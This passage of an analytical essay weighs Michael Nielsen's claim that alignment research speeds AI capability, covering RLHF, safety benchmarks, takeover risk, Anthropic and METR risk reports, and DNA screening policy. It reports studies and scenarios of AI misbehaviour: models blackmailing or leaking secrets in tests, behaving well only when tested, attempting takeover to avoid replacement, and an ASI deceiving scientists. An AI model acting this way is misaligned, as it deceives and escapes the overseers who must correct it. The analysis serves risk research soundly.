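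OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and Nielsen thinks RLHF played a crucial part in the launch by making ChatGPT far more polite. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of. The launch helped start a race towards ASI.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had wanted to solve harder problems, such as how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge, and several proposed solutions rely on the same components as RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Christiano also thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than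 by speculating.

Christiano gave several reasons to think the work on RLHF had not sped up AI much. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. Safety researchers were also a small share of the people working on AI, and few of them were trying to make it progress faster. If they had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then raced ahead more abruptly. He compared delaying AI by keeping it less useful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

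In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and that this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these wild guesses.

A critic in the comments thought the effect was much larger. They estimated that ChatGPT alone had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He was probably willing to accept it after learning that the critic put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase only 2 to 5 per cent. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because they thought the extra money would go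 more directly towards building very capable AI.

They also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the product. OpenAI had released two similar models, one with supervised fine-tuning and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney, its early Bing chatbot, without RLHF, and considered Sydney too badly behaved to be commercially viable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft might have trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

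Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models may have differed in other ways. The first comparison may also understate RLHF's commercial value. Companies worry more about a model's worst answers, which the press may report, than about its average ones, and RLHF could make more difference to the worst answers.

Nielsen calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". He doesn't offer his own estimate of the time lost. He worries that each new alignment technique will, as RLHF did, make a more powerful system acceptable to customers, governments and the press. If we lose a few weeks with every technique, the losses could add up. This is a fair point, but the techniques' benefits could also accumulate.

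Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. A company could train two copies of a model, one with RLHF and one without, and let hostile users attack both to see whether it could sell the one without RLHF. It would also help to know whether laboratories without ties to OpenAI's safety researchers were close to developing RLHF themselves. The critic thought they were not, whereas Christiano was confident that someone would have developed it.

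Even an exact figure for the time lost would not show how much harm the loss did. Christiano thought a lost week did little harm in 2018 because so few people were doing anything to reduce the risk from AI. Many more people work on it today, so a lost week probably does more harm. His defence of early RLHF is therefore weaker when applied to alignment techniques that companies introduce now.

### What safety benchmarks measure

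If alignment and capability are hard to tell apart, companies may present progress in capability as progress in safety. To measure how closely the two are related, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results on those benchmarks. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

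A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 per cent as low.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
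|---|---|---|
| Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resists jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
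| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks examined mostly tracked general capability. A company could therefore raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model, and advertise the result as an improvement in safety.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy in language models, because it also rewards being right more often. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

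These results support part of Nielsen's argument. The benchmarks closest to what RLHF aims for, which test whether people like a model's answers, are among those that track capability closely. But this shows that more capable models score better on alignment, while Nielsen claims that alignment research leads to more capable models. The correlations would look much the same if alignment research had never sped up capability progress.

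The result for biological weapons supports his wider argument more directly. The models that knew most in general also knew most about dangerous subjects. That is unsurprising for a test of knowledge, but it means that more capable models posed more of this danger by default. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that making models larger will not solve.

Later studies have mostly measured models' behaviour rather than their knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models use dangerous tools when acting as agents. The correlation between general capability and safety was only about 0.10, or 10 per cent on Ren and colleagues' scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was among those that used the tools most readily. Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but used them much less readily.

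*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' knowledge scores with their behaviour as agents. Models with higher scores tended to be better at completing ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models. The scores had no such consistent relation with safety. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, higher-scoring models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation shrank to −0.16 in an expanded group of 40 models.

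Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge could differ in safety depending on which company made them. This suggests that developers can improve safety by means other than adding capability. The evidence is exploratory, however, because the researchers tested only a few models from each company and ran each test once per model.

Some benchmarks are poor measures of safety for other reasons. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of an AI agent's actions. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models they tested. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent reduced safety to a pass or fail rate and ignored how severe each failure was. A company could do well on such a benchmark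 by fixing many minor faults that annoy customers while leaving a rare catastrophic one.

### Work that helps products more and work that helps them less

Nielsen's argument applies much better to some kinds of alignment work than to others. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind helps a company sell AI.

| Kind of work | Help to products |
|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and stay polite | Large, because customers notice the difference at once |
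| Supervising work that people cannot easily check | Growing, because it lets companies sell AI for harder tasks |
| Making models refuse dangerous requests | Small or negative for most customers, though it reassures governments |
| Detecting whether a model has hidden aims | Small at first, though reassuring results could lead companies to trust agents with more |
| Demonstrating how a model could deceive its supervisors | Little, and the publicity could reduce sales |

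Customers frustrated by refusals can push companies to weaken safeguards, as with Claude Fable 5's biology filters, so the market may supply too little alignment work on refusals. If so, Nielsen's advice to avoid work the market already wants is a reason to do more work on refusals.

Christiano similarly says that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that researchers should explain which important failure their work addresses. He favours work on rare failures with very high stakes, and on cases where a model has information that it leaves out of its answers to users. He also wants researchers to create small, harmless examples of failures that might one day be catastrophic. A commenter objected that the most realistic examples would require some of the abilities that would make a future system dangerous. The risk is real, but researchers can at least choose weaker examples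 when those would teach them nearly as much.

### If companies would pay for it anyway

People often object that companies would pay for the commercial kind of alignment whether or not any particular researcher helped. If so, a researcher who joins a company to do that work adds little to safety but also does little to speed up AI, because someone else would have done much the same work.

Suppose a researcher's work reduces risk by *B* but also increases it by *H* because it speeds up AI. If a share *q* of the work would have happened without them, their net effect is (1 − *q*)(*B* − *H*). If *q* is 90 per cent, both the benefit and the harm shrink to a tenth, but the work is still good on balance if *B* is larger than *H* and bad if *B* is smaller.

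Nielsen says alignment is well supplied, so an additional person should work on something else. He also says, while hoping he is wrong, that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. These claims are in tension because the more easily the companies could have replaced those researchers, the stronger his career advice is and the weaker his accusation.

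The two claims can both still be true of different people. Christiano and his colleagues worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, so the market was not yet supplying it. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the work must then have been either neutral, because others would have done it anyway, or harmful, because it sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has real effects even if others would eventually do it, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefits. He is right, though this means early work can do more harm as well as more good.

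The formula also assumes that the benefit and harm of a researcher's work are equally easy to replace. But a researcher who persuades a company to look for rare, catastrophic failures may add safety work that nobody else would have done, while most of the harm would have happened anyway because a replacement would have sped up the product just as much.

### How much harm would cancel the benefit

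We can calculate how much alignment research would have to worsen other dangers before it did more harm than good. Let *a* be the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control, and *b* the chance of one from dangerous technology if people keep control. The total risk of catastrophe is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

If *a* is 10 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, the total is 28 per cent. Halving *a* reduces the total to 24 per cent. To cancel that gain, the research would have to raise *b* from 20 per cent to about 24.2 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration.

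| | Loss of control (*a*) | Dangerous technology if control is kept (*b*) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the research | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Research halves *a* and leaves *b* unchanged | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Research halves *a*, break-even point | 5% | 24.2% | 28% |
| Research cuts *a* by one point, break-even point | 9% | 20.9% | 28% |

How easily research could raise *b* that much depends on what society would have done with the lost time. If each extra year of preparation lowered *b* by 5 percentage points, research that halved *a* would be worth doing unless it brought powerful AI forward by more than about ten months. For research that cut *a* by only one point, the limit would be about nine weeks.

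On these assumptions, whether RLHF did more good than harm could depend on who is right about ChatGPT. If RLHF cut *a* by one point and was responsible for ChatGPT's whole effect, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would mean a clear net benefit, while most of the critic's range of eight to sixteen weeks would mean net harm. If RLHF was responsible for only half the effect, even the critic's estimate would fall below nine weeks.

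The result also depends on how dangerous the world is to begin with. If *b* were 80 per cent, halving *a* would reduce the total only from 82 to 81 per cent, and a rise in *b* of about one point would cancel the gain. Anyone who thinks catastrophic technologies are very likely, as Nielsen does, therefore has good reason to worry about even a small speed-up, while those who think them unlikely can accept a much larger one.

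The calculation omits two opposing effects. Faster progress would also leave less time to prevent loss of control, which would raise *a*, but an aligned ASI might help people defend themselves against dangerous technology, which would lower *b*.

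## Whether aligned AI would protect against dangerous technology

An aligned ASI might stay under control and also protect people from the technologies Nielsen fears. If it protected them well enough, alignment research would be the best defence against both loss of control and those technologies. Several of Nielsen's readers have argued along these lines.

### An AI that declines to develop dangerous technology

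One reader of Nielsen's essay on LessWrong suggested aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The reader thought this could work because people have often seen dangers early, and an ASI should be able to look ahead at least as well. Physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) although nobody has made any.

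This kind of alignment requires more than doing what a user intends. If a medical laboratory asked for help with a promising therapy, the AI might have to refuse because of what other people could later do with the result. Few customers would pay for an AI that refuses such requests, so research on this kind of alignment is neglected safety work of the kind Nielsen himself recommends.

However, people have a mixed record of foreseeing danger. Companies had sold CFCs for decades before chemists realised that they could destroy ozone. Even a very good forecaster would miss some dangers. An AI might screen 100,000 research projects, of which 100 would lead to a catastrophic technology. If it has a 99 per cent chance of recognising each dangerous project, its chance of catching all 100 is only about 37 per cent. If it also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the harmless projects, it blocks about 5,000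 of them. Its developer would have good reason to loosen the rules, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's biology filters.

An ASI might be far more accurate than this, but the principle would constrain only the systems whose developers adopted it. To protect against a reckless rival, a cautious ASI would also need the power to stop it.

### Whether other defences only buy time

Another reader thought Nielsen had missed the main argument for putting alignment first. The reader argued that human-built defences are imperfect and only delay the danger, while an aligned ASI could protect people far more completely than human institutions can and so provide a stable long-term solution.

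Defences only buy time unless they improve faster than new dangers appear. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent. Defences that cut the risk to 0.1 per cent a year and then stop improving raise that chance to 90 per cent, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is only 37 per cent. If improving defences instead halve the risk every 20 years, starting from 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 75 per cent.

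Nielsen doubts that anyone can solve the problem permanently. He argues that every civilisation has to keep solving it, because even ASIs that had replaced humanity would have to worry about more powerful successors. An aligned ASI would therefore have to keep each new system aligned or prevent anyone from building one.

Protecting against dangerous technology would take enormous power. A third reader argued that an ASI with that power would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist, and that in practice it would end up serving one state or company. The second reader replied that people could instruct the ASI to preserve existing institutions and step in only against existential or near-existential dangers, or that the world could let a few countries develop ASI with United Nations observers. The third reader answered that a truly global project would first need something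 like a world government and agreement on moral philosophy.

That standard is too high, because people who disagree about most moral questions can still agree to prevent mass murder. A harder problem is that an ASI powerful enough to prevent it everywhere could also do many things nobody had agreed to.

### Takeover without new technology

Loss of control would be dangerous even if no recipe for ruin existed. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and that if they coordinated, they would then have the advantage even without superhuman inventions.

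Christiano described a political route in November 2026, at the annual lectures Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he warned that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

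Vaccines and cleaner air would not stop a rogue AI, so defences against dangerous technology cannot replace alignment. Someone who thinks we live in a friendly world, with no catastrophic technology within easy reach, still has reason to worry about rogue AI.

Nielsen agrees that the danger is real. He rejects the common reply that people could simply switch the systems off, since they could hardly switch off Facebook now that powerful interests depend on it. He also points out that people already give machines a lot of power, such as the trading algorithms that contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. But besides alignment, limits on what AI systems may control and reliable ways to tell who gave an order would also help. People would have to build both outside the AI system.

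### Trust before defence

Nielsen's alternative to alignment also needs trustworthy AI, because he expects people who build defences to rely on AI more and more. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay on LessWrong, shows how much trust this could require. Developers might tell AI agents to prevent a takeover and give them very broad powers. In the extreme case, the agents could do whatever they liked, including take over. They would have to stay obedient with almost unlimited powers, after being trained with few.

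The essay's author thinks it at least plausible that ordinary training methods would achieve this. But nobody could safely confirm in advance that they had, because a fully realistic test would require giving the AI the powers in question.

How much defenders need to trust an AI depends on whether they can check its work. They can test a software patch or a vaccine before using it, even if they don't trust the AI that designed it. They have much less chance to check the actions of an AI that watches a network and responds to attacks within seconds.

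Checking also takes time. Project Glasswing sent maintainers of open-source software more reports than they could handle. If people could safely let AI confirm and fix flaws without review, the slowest part of defence would speed up. Some alignment research is therefore also defence research, which makes Nielsen's division between technical and external alignment less sharp than it looks.

Plans to use AI for alignment research face the same difficulty. One of Nielsen's readers suggested that AI could compress decades of alignment work into months. Christiano has described a similar hope, that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while rapidly improving themselves. But people would need to judge whether to trust a solution from systems they did not yet know how to align.

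### Aligned with whom?

Even a perfectly aligned ASI does only what somebody intends. *Alignment is confinement*, a blog post written in reply to Nielsen, argues that human values conflict so radically that alignment with one faction might mean genocide for another. It then supposes that people have somehow agreed on a social welfare function, a precise rule for scoring how good each outcome is for society. An ASI that maximised this score might hide any discovery that people could use for mass killing, and might also deceive scientists to make them less likely to discover it themselves.

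Such an ASI would manage human abilities instead of extending them. The post compares it to a virtuous state that keeps a monopoly on dangerous capabilities, and the people under its care to pets.

Developers could try to avoid this by forbidding the ASI to deceive anyone, so that it refused openly, but an open refusal gives information away. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, a government that banned nuclear physics would only have made people wonder why. If an ASI answered every question in a field except one, a rival would know where to look. An honest ASI might therefore protect people less well than a deceptive one, unless it refused so broadly that its refusals revealed little. Such broad refusals would also deny people a lot of useful knowledge.

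### One leader, a few rivals or many owners

How much alignment would achieve depends on how many parties have ASI. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, said that alignment is the goal after all in the case of a singleton, where one ASI or the organisation that controls it dominates the world. His *Foom & Doom 1* discusses a scenario that could lead to a singleton, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.

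Nielsen replies that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and that the market would supply plenty of it. He thinks the focus on alignment has probably sped up progress towards a singleton while making one less likely, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated". This does not really answer Byrnes, because if a single system will decide everything, no outside institution could overrule it, and whether it is aligned matters more than almost anything else. Nielsen's reply works only if companies would align the system well enough without extra help.

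| World | What alignment secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One leading system | The system does what its controllers intend, which could include stopping dangerous technology | Who the controllers are, and whether anyone can remove them |
| A few rivals | Each government or company keeps control of its own system | War, arms races and theft |
| Many owners | Each system obeys its owner | Owners who want to cause a catastrophe |

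A single leader could keep its position only by preventing others from catching up, and other states might act before it could do so. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that many people, including some who run countries with nuclear weapons, would see even an aligned system as a threat because it would transform the world in ways they had not chosen.

The usual case for an American race to build ASI assumes that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumptions imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Alignment addresses only the loss of control. The damage to democracy could even be worse with an aligned system, since a leader who controlled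 one would depend much less on other people's cooperation.

With a few rivals, the main danger is conflict. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on data centres, to stop a rival from reaching ASI first. Alignment would do little to reduce this fear, because states would also fear an ASI that faithfully served a rival. But treaties between rivals depend on alignment, because a government that cannot control its own ASI cannot keep any promise about what that system will do.

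*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another LessWrong essay, suggests that people could survive with a handful of ASIs under different governments, but not indefinitely. More rivals make war more likely because *n* rivals form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could fight, which is 3 pairs for three rivals and 36 for nine, the present number of nuclear states. If each pair had a one in 10,000 chance per year of a devastating war, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 1.5 per cent with three rivals and 16 per cent with nine, and war would be almost certain with 100. Most pairs of states are not enemies, so the real risk would probably grow more slowly.

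The same essay is most pessimistic about the case where ASI has many owners. It predicts that someone will eventually order an ASI to hide, improve itself and attack before anyone else does. Decent owners would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner would probably move first. A reader objected that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could use the same advantage earlier to stop everyone else. The author replied that this might succeed but still be bloody, so decent people might put it off too long. After further discussion, the author concluded that the first groups with such systems would probably take that step despite the risk.

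All of this assumes that attack is easier than defence. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that a defender who can reliably stop an attack does not need to strike first. If defence were that reliable, alignment would be worth much more in a world where many people own AI systems, because well-meaning people's systems could protect them from the rest. Nielsen's external defences and his critics' aligned AI would each depend on the other.

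Current evidence suggests that the most advanced AI will have several owners. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, too short a lead for one company to dominate at today's pace. But if AI systems made research ten times faster, a company four months ahead would make more than three years' worth of today's progress before its nearest rival reached the company's starting point. Even then, the company might not remain the only owner. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano warned that China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. The American companies would then be unable to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

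### How pressing loss of control is now

Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment has risen. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) saw a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.

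In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from its models as of July was low, but their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

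The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not remove anything. After seeing examples missing from the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain their doubts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It supports this with several weaker claims, such as that the training used for these models was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it. Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only during tests could make several of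 these claims look true at once.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a model is safe because it is weak, stronger successors may not be safe, and automated AI research could bring them sooner.

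Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, opened his Toronto lectures by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and determine what happens on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10 per cent in the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50 per cent within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 25 per cent in each of the second and third years, provided no takeover has already happened.

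In the interview with Patel, he estimated a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control one.

These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades, is even more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, it puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively soon.

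METR's finding is compatible with Christiano's forecast, because METR assessed models that existed in July and he is mostly worried about systems that nobody has built yet. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expected its developers to replace it might attempt a takeover early, even with a poor chance of success. If the attempt failed, people might have some warning and could learn from it, but they should not count on this happening.

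If Christiano is roughly right, alignment deserves high priority even from people who share Nielsen's fears about technology. With a 50 per cent risk from loss of control, and a 20 per cent risk from dangerous technology if people keep control, research that halved the first risk would do net harm only if it raised the second above about 47 per cent.

### What the two camps disagree about

Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. When Nielsen's readers write that an aligned ASI would protect everyone, they mean a system with good judgement and the power to act on it, whereas Nielsen usually means only an obedient system. He has also proposed a broader version of the alignment problem, which is how a civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. Many of his critics would share that goal.

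People also disagree about the facts. Those who expect one developer to pull far ahead have good reason to put alignment first, while those who expect dozens of owners of powerful AI should expect less protection from it, especially if attack is easier than defence. The small gap between competitors today supports the second expectation, but it is little evidence of what will happen if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

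In practice, Nielsen and his critics mostly disagree about what an additional researcher should do. Nielsen accepts that ASI must be aligned, and several of his critics accept that alignment is not enough. They also agree on some policies. Nielsen favours a pause or slowdown, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, and MIRI wants governments to halt development.

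Nielsen's case against additional alignment work is weakest for work on controlling very capable systems. The market does not seem to supply enough of this work, since METR found that risk at one leading company was still low mainly because its models were limited. Researchers who can contribute without greatly speeding up AI have good reason to do so, even if Nielsen is right about dangerous technology.

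## Safety measures outside the AI systems

External alignment, Nielsen's term for making the world outside an AI system safe, has usually been slower and more expensive than improving a product. Nielsen admits that nobody has a convincing programme for it. Of the many partial proposals, some try to build protection early, while others try to stop dangerous research, control materials, limit the damage or catch attackers.

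### Building protection first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Bostrom coined the term in 2002 for threats to humanity's existence, and Bostrom (2019) extended it to anything that could devastate civilisation. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, the order of invention still matters. If a weapon would arrive in 2040 and its remedy in 2045, people would be exposed for five years. Delaying the weapon by two years and bringing the remedy forward by three would remove the exposure. The approach cannot provide lasting protection where attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

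In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that people should speed up technologies that favour defence without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks these authorities are often a source of danger themselves, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters slow the virus, pocket devices detect it, and 60 per cent of people follow basic precautions, so the outbreak ends within two months. Several weak measures can stop an outbreak together because their effects multiply. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and each measure cuts the spread by a third, then one measure reduces new infections per case to two, two measures reduce them to 1.33, and three reduce them to 0.89. The outbreak shrinks once each case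 causes fewer than one new infection on average.

Nielsen uses "coceleration" to mean speeding up safety and capability together, including the kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to supply. The term describes an aim more than a method. It also fits awkwardly with his later support for a pause or slowdown, unless safety is so far behind that capability work has to slow or stop while safety catches up.

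All three approaches require people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, shows how hard this can be. A missile shield looks defensive but may make the country that has it readier to strike first. A vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it from the other side. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help people defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call ASI protective, though he finds it plausible that defence will require ASI.

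Finished products are easier to classify as defensive or offensive than basic knowledge is. An air filter is of little use to an attacker, but a better theory of how viruses infect cells could help both attackers and defenders. If deep understanding enables both good and bad uses, as Nielsen says, funders have the most influence when they choose what to build with it. They can direct AI towards vaccines and software patches, but they will find it much harder to make a general advance in biology favour defence.

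### Deciding not to build something

Scientists sometimes recognize a dangerous technology early enough to stop developing it. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that mirror bacteria could do unprecedented harm to people, animals and plants, and thought that creating one would take at least another decade. They wanted researchers not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell themselves and gave up that goal.

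Scientists have since discussed the risk at international meetings, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Much of the debate is about how much related research to restrict, because mirror-image molecules are promising as medicines and do not have to be part of a living organism.

This is encouraging evidence that understanding can reveal a danger before anyone creates it, but the case was an easy one. Few laboratories were working towards a mirror organism, no company was about to profit greatly from one, and researchers could give up the organism and still get most of the medical benefits. The call also relied on voluntary agreement, which a single determined laboratory could ignore.

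Governments can impose restraint too. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a US policy of 28 July that restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities, and "international research of concern". Earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while this policy covers research based on its potential consequences. That suits AI-assisted discovery better, because a list can't include dangers that nobody has found yet. But reviewers then have to predict the consequences, which experts have a mixed record of doing.

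Restraint is much harder to achieve with AI itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. Nielsen and some of his critics favour a pause or slowdown, but companies and states would have to give up large, immediate gains, and anyone who cheated could pull ahead.

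Buterin says the best objection to his approach is that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before anyone can build the defences. If legal liability did not slow its development enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured company.

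If AI computing power triples every year, a 90 per cent cut would set it back about two years, and a 99 per cent cut about four. Developers would still have their improved algorithms, and chips made before the scheme would lack the control. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their own from any safety rules. Even a successful pause would only give people more time, which they would have to use to prepare.

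### Screening orders for DNA

Some dangerous projects need materials that only a few suppliers sell. In biology, the closest example is synthetic DNA, which researchers order from specialist companies or make on benchtop machines. Suppliers can check each order for dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. These checks fit Nielsen's argument well because they work the same way whether the customer had help from an aligned AI, a rogue one or none.

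The United States has changed its rules on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them back to voluntary guidance in 2010. OSTP, the White House science office, presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it.

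The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening tools that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
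- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening.

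*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other objections from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, although many older ones are in use, and that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part in time.

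Screening also works best against dangers that scientists already recognise. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences. It also wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June.

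American rules could have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would then face screening at least four times in five, and each attempt could lead to a report to the authorities. But even a high screening rate would give little protection if attackers could find out which suppliers were lax, so Sentinel Bio wants policies and public disclosures to keep them uncertain about this.

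### Preparing for abilities that spread

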